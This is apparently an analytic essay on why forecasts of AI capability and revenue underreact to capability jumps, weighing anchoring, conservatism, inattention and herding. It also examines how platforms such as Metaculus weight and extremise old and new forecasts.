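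Edwards called this conservatism and thought it happened mainly because people combine evidence badly. In his view, they understand what each chip means but can't work out what twelve chips mean together. Similarly, someone could correctly judge each of six AI releases to be modest evidence of faster progress without noticing that together they are strong evidence.

Augenblick and colleagues argue instead that people often know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. They therefore react too much to weak news and too little to strong news. In one experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. Participants underreacted when the decks differed a lot, as Edwards would have expected, but when the decks were nearly the same,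 they treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. Most earlier experiments had missed this overreaction because they used only fairly strong signals.

The same pattern appeared among basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted late in it, when a basket is stronger evidence of who will win. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when expiry was months away, but not in the last two weeks before expiry.

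A capability jump is strong evidence about next year's benchmark scores and much weaker evidence about whether AGI will exist in 2045. If this theory is right, we would expect forecasters to underreact to the jump when predicting benchmark scores, and they may overreact when predicting AGI. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes a similar pattern in surveys about the economy and financial markets, where underreaction is more common over short horizons and for quantities whose changes tend to last. Changes in AI capabilities do tend to last, since models rarely lose an ability for long.

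The form of the question may also matter. In the experiments in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people underreacted to new information when they inferred the underlying state of the world, but overreacted to the same information when they revised a forecast. Someone forecasting AI progress might therefore be slow to accept that it has sped up, yet raise their forecast of next December's benchmark score too much. Something like this may have happened after o3 was announced. AI Digest respondents who answered after the announcement slightly overestimated the FrontierMath score, while Todd says he kept underestimating the faster trend until the end of 2025.

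### Staying close to a number

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring.

Professional forecasters also anchor, though on relevant numbers rather than random ones. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2007) found that forecasts of monthly American economic figures from 1990 to 2006 were too close to the figures for previous months. For example, if last month's figure was 100 and the evidence points to 200 this month, forecasters might say 170. The result would then tend to be about 30 above the forecast, and an outsider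 could predict that error. Bond traders apparently did predict such errors, because yields responded only to the part of each surprise that anchoring couldn't explain.

Last month's estimate is informative, so forecasters who stay close to it are making a mistake only if doing so leads to predictable errors. The same is true of a benchmark score shown beside a forecasting question.

### Not looking

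Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis based a 2002 economic model on inattention. In each quarter, only some people take in new information, and everyone else keeps following old plans. When they set that share at 25%, people updated once a year on average. Inattention can be sensible because keeping up takes time. A volunteer with forecasts on sixty Metaculus questions would need ten hours a month to spend ten minutes updating each one monthly.

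Researchers can't use Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to distinguish inattention from partial revision, so they need individual forecasts. Suppose 100 people all forecast 20%, news then warrants 40%, and a month later the average is 28%. Under pure inattention, 40 people have moved to 40% and 60 are still at 20%, whereas under anchoring or conservatism, most people are near 28%.

### Following other people

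Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can ignore their own evidence. Suppose people say in turn whether AI progress will speed up, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If the first two say no, a third person whose clue points to yes should still say no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice, so a hundred answers may contain little more information than two.

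The cascade forms because the answers are yes or no. If people give probabilities instead, the third person will answer 30%, but would have answered 7% if their clue had agreed with the first two, so later forecasters can infer the clue from the answer. Complete cascades should therefore be rare on a platform such as Metaculus, although people can still give too much weight to the crowd.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different motive for herding in 1990. A professional who is wrong looks less incompetent if everyone else made the same mistake, because they share the blame. An economist who privately expects AGI in 2029 might therefore say 2040 to match the consensus, even if they have learned nothing from other people's forecasts.

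The best experiment on herding comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Da and Huang, reports that users who looked at more public information, including other people's forecasts, gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts improved, but the average forecast got worse. To rule out differences between types of user, the researchers randomly restricted what some users could see for some stocks, and the independent forecasts again produced a better average. According to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), Estimize's average beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's forecasts and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

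Herding can make individual forecasts more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose 100 people each have an independent estimate with a typical error of 10 points, and all of them can see an early consensus with a typical error of 5. Someone who moves their estimate halfway to the consensus cuts their own typical error from 10 points to 5.6. But if everyone does so, the average forecast has a typical error of about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if they had all ignored the consensus. If the early consensus was too low because it predated a capability jump, half of its shortfall would remain in the new average.

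Many professional forecasters do the opposite of herding: they exaggerate how far their views differ from the consensus. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test based on how often results land above or below a forecast. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst expects $1.20. If the analyst publishes $1.20, actual earnings should be higher about half the time. If the analyst herds and publishes $1.10, earnings will be higher more than half the time. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes $1.30, they will be higher less than half the time. The financial analysts in the study tended to exaggerate.

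Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, found something similar in exchange-rate forecasts from 1995 to 2024. One test indicated herding in 86% of cases when it used the current consensus, but in only 44% when it used the previous one. The current consensus reflects news that each forecaster has also just heard, so forecasters who respond to it independently can appear to herd. Their other tests more often suggested that forecasters move away from the consensus. But *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerages, which change how many analysts follow a company, and reports strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. The evidence from finance is therefore mixed and gives no general reason to expect herding among AI forecasters.

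### What to look for in AI forecasts

Each cause should leave different traces in individual forecasts:

| Cause | Forecasts after a capability jump | What should reduce the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Many unchanged, some fully revised | Telling people the news and asking them again |
| Conservatism | Most revised, but by too little | Helping people combine the evidence |
| Anchoring | Most revised, but still too close to a starting number | Showing a newer number, or none |
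| Herding | Forecasts move towards a visible consensus, and their spread shrinks | Hiding the consensus |
| Missing information | Sensible given what is public, but behind what insiders know | Releasing the results |

Forecasters who pay attention may still leave their forecasts unchanged. Nearly half of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' biosecurity study had seen the trial results and judged, rightly or wrongly, that the results didn't change the risk. The average may also move slowly because of how old and new forecasts are pooled, even if everyone who answers updates fully on new evidence.

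### The revenue question

A question in AI Digest's survey for 2025 shows how an old starting number can make a forecast less accurate. Respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The page displayed recent figures that added up to $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

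The revenue figures shown to respondents were already out of date when the survey opened on 30 November 2024. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces them: $3.6 billion for OpenAI, from August 2024; $1 billion for Anthropic, projected for the end of the year; and $0.1 billion for xAI, from November. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and noted that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year.

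| | Starting revenue | Growth factor | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4 | $16 billion |
| Newer start, tripled | $6.4 billion | 3 | $19.2 billion |
| Newer start, growth implied by the median | $6.4 billion | 3.4 | $21.8 billion |
| Result | $6.4 billion | 4.8 | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI concludes that a newer baseline would have brought forecasts much closer to the result, but that the miss was due more to how fast revenue grew. However, the median forecast implies growth of 3.4 times the displayed baseline, and on that basis the two errors are about equally large. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, which is the product of a factor of about 1.36 from the old baseline and about 1.40 from underestimating growth.

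Ajeya Cotra, who answered the survey, confirms on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she used the displayed number. She says she must have multiplied it by the growth she thought likely, which gave her $17 billion. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, but decided that this hadn't affected her answer. Epoch AI found that only two of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts had clearly used full-year revenue.

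Multiplying a baseline by a growth rate is a reasonable method, so a forecaster who does it with an old baseline isn't necessarily anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. Respondents could also have started from OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the page displayed. Adding $3 billion for Anthropic and a little for xAI gives about $15 billion, also close to the median. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which number people used.

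The mistake about the growth rate was more forgivable. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). People who assumed revenue would triple were repeating the latest rate, and technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. Respondents should still have been less certain. Among those who gave 80% confidence intervals, only 58% of the intervals contained the answer.

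Using a newer baseline didn't prevent the next forecast from being too low. In January 2026, Cotra started from the correct figure of about $30.5 billion and forecast $110 billion for the end of the year. This implied 3.6-fold growth, slower than in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August.

Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) asked forecasters the 2025 question and let them change their answers throughout the year. Their combined estimate was eventually $29.9 billion, very close to the result. Only 13 people took part, and the test was easy because most of the year's revenue reports were public by the end. Still, if these forecasters started with too low an estimate, they didn't stick to it.

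### Other baselines that were wrong

AI Digest's respondents underestimated Cybench more than any other benchmark. Binksmith and colleagues say they showed respondents a best score of 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct score, they would have forecast 72%. If they had expected AI to solve the same share of the unsolved problems, they would have forecast about 68%. The old baseline accounts for perhaps a third to a half of the 20-point miss.

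On SWE-Bench Verified the error was in the opposite direction, and the median forecast of 88% was too high. After OpenAI announced o3, the survey displayed the model's score of 71.7%, but OpenAI had given it five attempts at each problem. The question allowed only one attempt, and the record under that rule was about 62%. Some people who answered before the survey added o3's score had reasoned from 55% and gave lower forecasts.

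The forecasts on these questions erred in the same direction as their baselines, whether the baseline was too high or too low. This fits anchoring, but it would also happen if forecasters extrapolated competently from the number they saw. It makes herding and general scepticism about AI less likely as the main causes, because neither would explain why forecasts were too high when the baseline was.

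LEAP's time-horizon forecasts may be another example of anchoring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median date for an eight-hour time horizon was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Yet all three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were two to two and a half times the record when the survey opened. The groups may all have started from that record and roughly doubled it. If they had started from the 3.1 hours that METR reported eighteen days after the survey opened, the same multiples would have given 6 to 7 hours. However, groups often agree more about the next eight months than about the next decade, so the similarity may have another cause.

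### Two trends and a logarithmic scale

Todd has explained his own misses in more detail than most forecasters. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast about halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend.

Splitting the difference was sensible at first. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely should have a central forecast between them and a wide range. Staying there as evidence accumulates is a mistake. Suppose each quarter's results are twice as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one. A forecaster who starts at 50% should give the fast trend 67% after one quarter, 80% after two, 89% after three and 94% after a year. Todd published his main forecasts in March 2025 and had corrected them by the end of the year, about as quickly as the forecaster in this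 example should. A forecaster who was still halfway between the trends in the spring of 2026 would have been underreacting.

Cotra did something similar with her 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that she suspected the time horizon was doubling faster than its long-run trend but wasn't sure, so she went only slightly above the nearly 20 hours that trend implied. Doubling every four months, as it had since mid-2024, would have taken the record from 4 hours and 49 minutes to about 39 hours in a year. Measured in doublings, she moved only about a third of the way from the long-run trend to the faster one, although the faster trend had lasted for well over a year.

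Todd also misread progress that was steady on a logarithmic scale. An increase from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. Suppose a score has doubled from 5% to 10% in six months. Someone who adds 5 points every six months will forecast 20% a year later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 40%. The doubling has to slow as the score approaches 100%, so a forecaster also has to consider how close the benchmark is to that slowdown.

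This error resembles slow updating but has a different cause. Todd could have read every new result the day it came out, ignored everyone else's forecast and still been too low each time, because he was extrapolating from the results incorrectly. Asking him for forecasts more often would not have fixed this. A forecaster who makes this mistake needs a better method of extrapolation.

These accounts fit conservatism, or anchoring on an old trend, better than they fit inattention. Todd and Cotra follow AI for a living and knew the relevant results. But they were explaining their errors after learning the outcome, when it is easy to find a plausible explanation. They are also unusually reflective forecasters, and others may have been wrong for more mundane reasons, such as spending very little time on the question.

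### Do AI forecasters herd?

LEAP's experts answer a survey without seeing a live crowd forecast. They have still forecast too little progress on several benchmarks, so the lag can occur without a live consensus. They also disagree widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. When forecasting the share of new American drug sales in 2040 that would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter said at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less.

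Such disagreements would be hard to sustain if people were herding strongly on one shared opinion. People may still herd within their own camps, with optimists following optimists and sceptics following sceptics. Because LEAP publishes its results, the superforecasters' later move towards the experts may also have been partly herding.

People can herd only toward what they believe others think, and that belief may be wrong. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what they thought the median answer in their own field would be. The AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters overestimated their group's median, guessing 30% when it was 15%.

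This survey shows little sign of herding, since AI experts who wanted to match their peers would probably have answered closer to 32%. But experts who overestimate their colleagues' scepticism might tone down their forecasts in public. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing less sceptical views, which would make those views seem rarer than they are. The people who chose to take part may also have been unusually confident about digital minds, in which case they could have judged their wider field correctly. The survey question is about consciousness, and experts may know much more about their colleagues' views on AI capabilities.

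Capability forecasting shows hints of social pressure too. After Cotra published a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, several other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high, including some she considered more bullish than herself. A month and a half later she wrote that 10% felt about right "again". In August, Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's help to software engineers, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Deferring to informed colleagues is often wise, and it counts as herding only if he gave their opinions more weight than their information deserved. In hindsight the slower figure was probably wrong, but it may still have been reasonable in August.

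Herding seems most plausible on Metaculus, because it displays the community prediction beside the question. Someone could test this with the individual forecasts. If people herd, each forecaster's revisions should move towards the last median that person saw, and outcomes should tend to lie further from that median than the new forecasts do. As the exchange-rate study showed, comparing revisions with the current median wouldn't be enough, because a new AI model can change everyone's forecasts at once.

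Inattention better explains the Metaculus standstill of 2026. The question received few comments, and forecasters on the companion question left a lot of probability on dates that had already passed. Herding could have made this worse by encouraging the few people who returned to stay near an old median.

### What only insiders can see

Outside forecasters can also update late because AI companies know about results months before anyone else. METR needed access to Anthropic's private records to estimate that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. Forecasters who missed this acceleration may have made good use of all the information available to them.

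If missing information explained most of the lag, people inside AI companies should forecast faster progress than outsiders and be right. The evidence is mixed. The heads of these companies did forecast faster progress than almost anyone else, and Todd found that they were only a little too optimistic. But they also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and this may sometimes be why they were right, rather than better information.

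In LEAP's first three surveys, forecasts from industry experts looked much like those from economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is a weak test of inside knowledge, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at a leading AI company, and many of those 20 probably couldn't see unreleased models outside their own team.

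Revenue is a better test because a company knows its own sales better than anyone else does. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026. According to You and Bye, its annualised revenue had risen about sevenfold by the end of July, from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion. OpenAI's budget assumed growth of roughly 2.2 times, which was much closer to what happened. Companies may give investors cautious figures that they expect to beat, and their projections may refer to revenue over the whole year. Even so, Anthropic seems to have made the same mistake as outsiders by expecting growth to slow.

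### How strong is the evidence, and what would settle it?

The best-supported explanation for the lag in surveys and expert panels is that forecasters start from old numbers and rely too much on old growth rates. Several forecasts missed in the same direction as the errors in the baselines shown to respondents, and two careful forecasters say they held back from projecting a faster trend. This evidence is moderate at best, because it comes from a handful of questions, most of them in one survey, and because anchoring looks the same as competent extrapolation from a bad number. Herding has the least evidence, but it has also had the fewest suitable tests.

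A randomised experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would recruit about 400 forecasters, collect their answers to several questions about the next year, and ask again after the next big AI release. Before the second round they would vary three things independently:

- **The baseline.** Half the participants would see the latest figure and half would see one from six months earlier, with its date clearly marked. To isolate anchoring, everybody would also get a list of more recent results, so that nobody depended on the old figure for information.
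- **Other people's forecasts.** Half would see the median of ten randomly chosen answers from the first round, and half would see nothing. Some people would see a high median and others a low one by luck alone, which would show how far they follow it.
- **Attention.** Half would have to read a one-page account of the new release and answer every question again. The others would get an ordinary invitation to update if they wished, with the same account available behind a link.

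If anchoring is the main cause, people who see the old baseline should give lower forecasts even though they also have the newer results. If herding is the main cause, forecasts should move toward the randomly chosen medians more than the opinions of ten people justify, and the group that sees no median should produce the better average. If inattention is the main cause, the required reading should remove most of the lag. If none of the three makes much difference, conservatism or a poor method of extrapolation becomes more likely, and researchers could test those by giving some participants the trend already worked out.

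On the revenue question, the old baseline was too low by a factor of 1.36. With 170 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as that error, if forecasts typically differ from one another by a factor of about 1.6. AI Digest's revenue question had 317 respondents, which is nearly enough. Testing whether hiding the medians improves accuracy would take many more questions, because a single surprising outcome can make either group look better.

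Testing whether missing information causes the lag would need help from an AI company. The company could show unreleased benchmark results in confidence to a random half of a panel of forecasters, and the researchers could seal all the forecasts until the model came out. Comparing the two halves' forecasts would show how much of the lag comes from information that outsiders can't see.

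## How should old and new forecasts be combined?

A pooled forecast that gives every forecaster's latest answer equal weight will lag behind a capability jump, because it includes old answers from people who haven't returned to the question. This happens even if everyone who does return updates perfectly. Giving newer forecasts more weight shortens the delay but makes the pooled forecast noisier and more likely to follow a false alarm.

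### Three hundred forecasts and thirty revisions

Suppose 300 people have forecast the chance that AI will pass some test by 2028. Their answers are spread evenly from 5% to 35%, so the mean and the median are both 20%. Then a company releases a model that should make everyone raise their forecast by 20 points. Within a week, 30 people from across the range do so.

The plain mean rises by 30 × 20 ÷ 300 = 2 points, to 22%. The plain median rises less, to 21.7%. The 270 old forecasts still lie between 5% and 35%, nine to each percentage point, and the revised ones are all above 25%, so the middle forecast is at 5 + 150 ÷ 9 = 21.7%. The right answer is now 40%, so the pooled forecast has moved at most a tenth of the way there, even though the forecasters who returned made no mistakes.

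Real crowds often contain many unrevised forecasts. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) analyses forecasts of 166 geopolitical events from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Experts gave a median of one forecast per question and a mean of 1.8.

### How Metaculus weights forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest prediction from each forecaster and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest (N). Prediction number n gets a weight proportional to

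e^√n,

and the community prediction is the weighted median. With 300 forecasters, the newest prediction has about 12 million times the weight of the oldest. The newest 30 together have 61% of the total weight, so in the example above the community prediction would reach 32% within the week.

Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N forecasters have to predict or update to change the community prediction substantially. For 300 forecasters that is about 17 people, and the 17 most recent hold 41% of the weight. The share is similar on any large question because √(N − √N) is about √N − ½, so the weight falls by a factor of about e^½ over the newest √N predictions, which leaves them with roughly 39% of the total. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, such as the one on general AI, √N is about 44, and the newest 60 or so forecasters would hold half the weight if every forecast still counted.

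A small active group can therefore move the community prediction quickly, but only by entering new forecasts. The weights depend on a prediction's rank, not its age. If nobody returns to a question for two years, every weight stays the same, so this formula could not have prevented a standstill like the one in 2026.

The formula can also make the community prediction move too far. Some people look at a new release, decide it doesn't matter and leave their forecast alone, so they can't be told apart from people who never looked. Suppose 60 of the 300 forecasters studied the release, and half of them raised their forecast by 20 points while the other half saw no reason to change. The average forecast among those 60 is 30%, but the community prediction is 32%.

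Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that lets forecasters who haven't changed their minds enter the same forecast again with today's date. If the 30 unconvinced forecasters use it at about the time the others revise, the newest 60 predictions hold 86% of the weight and the community prediction is 29%. But someone who reaffirms old forecasts without rethinking them will make old opinions count as new.

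Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms them. It sends a reminder first. The limit is about five weeks for a one-year question and three years for a thirty-year one. The rule is therefore weakest on long-running questions about AGI, where developers can release dozens of models before a forecast expires. A limit set in months would suit those questions better, provided enough forecasters returned to keep the pool large.

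Withdrawing a forecast can shift the aggregate in a way that looks like a response to news. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Time decay and extremising

The Good Judgment Project used three corrections that many later forecasting systems have copied. It gave recent forecasts more weight (time decay), gave more weight to people with good records, and adjusted the pooled probability at the end. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) writes the first two as

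pooled forecast ∝ sum of (time weight × skill weight^γ × individual forecast),

where γ controls how much a good record counts.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the project's main test, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events through either a prediction market or polls that asked for probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but team polls with all three corrections beat the market. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. This is encouraging for AI forecasting, although even the long questions in that tournament ran for far less time than questions about AGI.

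Time decay can be mild. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reuses 694,442 of the project's forecasts and applies a rule that keeps the most recent 72%. In the example with 300 people, this rule would keep 216 forecasts, including the 30 revised ones, and their mean would be 22.8%. The rule removes the oldest forecasts but does little to correct for a jump that happened last week.

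The final adjustment is called extremising, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. Suppose three people all start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that justifies going to 70%. Someone who had all three independent clues would multiply the odds, (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, and say 93%. The average of the three forecasts is only 70%, because each person knows just a third of the evidence. Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

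extremised odds = (pooled odds)^d.

If the three people had all found the same clue, 70% would already be right and extremising would make it worse.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested both corrections on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The figures are Brier scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

| Method | Equal weights | Metaculus's recency weights |
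|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremised | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Recency weighting reduced the error by 10% to 12%, and extremising reduced it by 3% to 4%. Sevilla chose the values of the extremising factor d (about 1.5) after seeing the outcomes, which biases the results in favour of extremising. But a method that takes its factor of about 1.73 from theory had the same score of 0.111.

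Skill weighting added very little on Metaculus. Alongside the community prediction, the site used to publish a forecast from a more elaborate model that weighted and calibrated each user. Metaculus reports that this forecast had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus retired the model in November 2024.

### Extremising a stale forecast

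After a capability jump, extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. In the worked example, recency weighting brought the community prediction to 32% when the right answer was 40%. Extremising with d = 1.55 would lower it to 24%. It worsens any pooled forecast that is below 50% and already too low. The same adjustment sharply lowers estimates of small risks, turning a 5% chance of catastrophe into 1%.

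This happens because the formula treats 50% as the place where everyone started. A commenter on Sevilla's post, AlexMennen, suggested starting instead from the crowd's own earlier odds on the same question:

adjusted log-odds = earlier log-odds + d × (pooled log-odds − earlier log-odds).

With an earlier forecast of 20% and a pooled forecast of 32%, the formula gives 40%. It matches the correct forecast exactly only by luck, but it moves the pooled forecast in the right direction because it extends the crowd's latest revision instead of moving away from an arbitrary midpoint. If all 300 people had already revised, the formula would have wrongly raised a correct forecast of 40% to 53%. Sevilla replied that he would like to see the idea tested on Metaculus data. Such a test seems worth running for AI questions, where the crowd's starting point is often far from 50%.

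### What speed costs

Old forecasts contain information, and discarding them makes the result noisier. With 300 forecasters, an average that uses Metaculus's weights is about as noisy as a plain average of 63 people. If each person's forecast has an independent error of 15 points, the typical error from noise rises from 0.9 points to 1.9. In the worked example, that increase is small compared with moving ten points closer to the right answer. But these figures assume independent errors, and a misleading story can push everyone in the same direction.

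A simple tracking model shows how far an estimate should move when news is unreliable. Suppose the right answer changes by a random amount each month, and a forecaster then gets a signal that equals the right answer plus some noise. The forecaster moves a fraction K of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (signal − old estimate).

The best K depends on a single number, q, which is the variance of the real monthly change divided by the variance of the noise:

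K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

To derive this, let P be the variance of the estimate's error just before a signal arrives, with all variances in units of the noise variance. The best response is K = P/(P + 1), so a forecaster should move further when the old estimate is less reliable. After the move, the error variance is P(1 − K), which equals K. The next month's change adds q, so in the long run P = K + q. Substituting this into the expression for K gives K² = q(1 − K), and the formula is its positive solution.

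Suppose that the right median date for AGI typically shifts by a little over three months each month, and that the signal from each month's news is typically off by ten months. Then q is about 0.1, and a forecaster should move 27% of the way towards each signal (K = 0.27). If AI progress speeds up so that the right date typically shifts by ten months each month, q is 1 and the forecaster should move 62% of the way. The table gives the typical error in the forecast date for each combination.

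| | K = 0.27 | K = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change (q = 0.1) | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Fast change (q = 1) | 11.4 months | 7.9 months |

Forecasters who keep updating at their old rate after progress speeds up have errors 44% larger than necessary, compared with 31% for those who update quickly when little is changing. If it's unclear which period we are in, these numbers are a reason to choose a fairly high K. Both figures depend on the noise staying the same. If faster progress also brings more hype and more misleading demonstrations, q rises by less, and K should also rise by less.

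Using the same K every month makes the weight on older signals decay exponentially. With K = 0.27, the latest signal gets 27% of the weight, the one before it 20% and the one before that 14%. With K = 0.62, the weights are 62%, 24% and 9%. An organiser who chose K when AI was changing slowly should therefore raise it when progress accelerates.

The model assumes that the right answer is as likely to rise as to fall. This is reasonable for a forecast of a fixed event, since good forecasters can't predict the average direction of their own revisions. It doesn't hold for AI ability, which mostly goes up. If ability grows steadily, an estimate with K = 0.27 stays about 2.7 months behind. For a time horizon that doubles every four months, the estimate would always be about 37% too low. Raising K to 0.62 would reduce the error to 10%, but estimating both the current level and the growth rate, and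 projecting forward from them, is better.

### Speeding up only when something has changed

Exponential decay makes sense if events that invalidate old forecasts arrive at a constant average rate. But AI news comes in bursts, so any fixed decay rate will be too slow just after a big release and too fast in a quiet month. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) tries to detect the bursts from the forecasts themselves.

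Their method assumes a 10% chance that something important happened between any two consecutive forecasts. For each possible moment of change, it compares the forecasts made before and after, sorted into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The more the two sets differ, the more likely it is that a real change occurred then. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the most recent change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, forecasts shifted during a flurry of activity in early August 2017. By October, forecasts made after the flurry had weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones had weights below 0.25.

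Hassoun and colleagues compared this with three simpler rules on 650 Metaculus questions. One of them, which uses only the newest 20% of forecasts, comes from *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023). That paper starts from the expectation that forecasts improve as an event approaches. The table also shows what the simpler rules would give in the example with 300 people, where the right answer is 40%.

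| Weighted median using | Forecast in the example | Brier score on 650 questions |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts equally | 21.7% | 0.143 |
| The newest 20% only | 30% | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 39% | 0.151 |
| Change-point weights | – | 0.137 |

The exponential rule comes closest in the example but did worst on real questions. It reduces each forecast's weight by 10% for every newer one, so its result is about as noisy as an average of 19 forecasts, however many people take part. It also follows every temporary swing in opinion. The example favors this rule because I assumed that the news was real and that everyone read it correctly, which is when giving most weight to recent forecasts works best.

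Sevilla found a clear gain from recency weighting, but in the second study, keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts brought no gain. The two studies used different questions and different weights, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. The questions in the second study were open for 145 days on average, so neither result helps much in choosing the best decay rate for a question that will stay open for decades. Change-point weighting can detect a change only after enough people have entered new forecasts, and its estimates moved in the wrong direction when the crowd's did.

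### Do good forecasters make small updates?

Advice to react faster seems to conflict with a well-known result about individual forecasters. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project. They measured how often each person updated, how far the forecast moved on average when it changed, and how often the person re-entered the same forecast. An average move of 28 points, as when someone goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9%, is large. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large revisions.

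But the people who made small steps owed their advantage to better *initial* forecasts, so the small steps were not the whole reason for their better scores. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct. The tracking model gives the same result, since a smaller P means a smaller K. Frequent updaters, by contrast, looked at more information and improved over time.

There is also experimental evidence. The researchers explain in Scientific American that they gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of forecasting training. The trained group made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. Training may have improved accuracy in other ways too, but Atanasov and colleagues found that the smaller updates accounted for part of the gain.

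The result describes averages over hundreds of geopolitical questions, where most days bring little news, so it doesn't mean that forecasters should respond to a capability jump in small steps. Someone who usually moves two points at a time can still be right to move twenty when a model doubles the previous record. Spreading those twenty points over ten weeks without learning anything new is slow updating.

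The study suggests that some of the benefit of recency weighting may come from the skill of people who update often, and not from the freshness of their forecasts, because those people are always near the top of Metaculus's ranking. It also casts some doubt on the reaffirm button, which gives the same high rank to people who confirm old forecasts, because such people tended to be less accurate in the tournament. An organiser with enough data could give reaffirmed forecasts less weight than revised ones and check whether accuracy improves.

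### When individuals overreact and their average doesn't

Bordalo and colleagues found that individual economic forecasters tend to overreact to news, while their average underreacts. They estimate that individuals respond about 50% more strongly than they should. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason the average is slow, because few of these forecasters leave their numbers unchanged in a given quarter. Their revisions often go in different directions.

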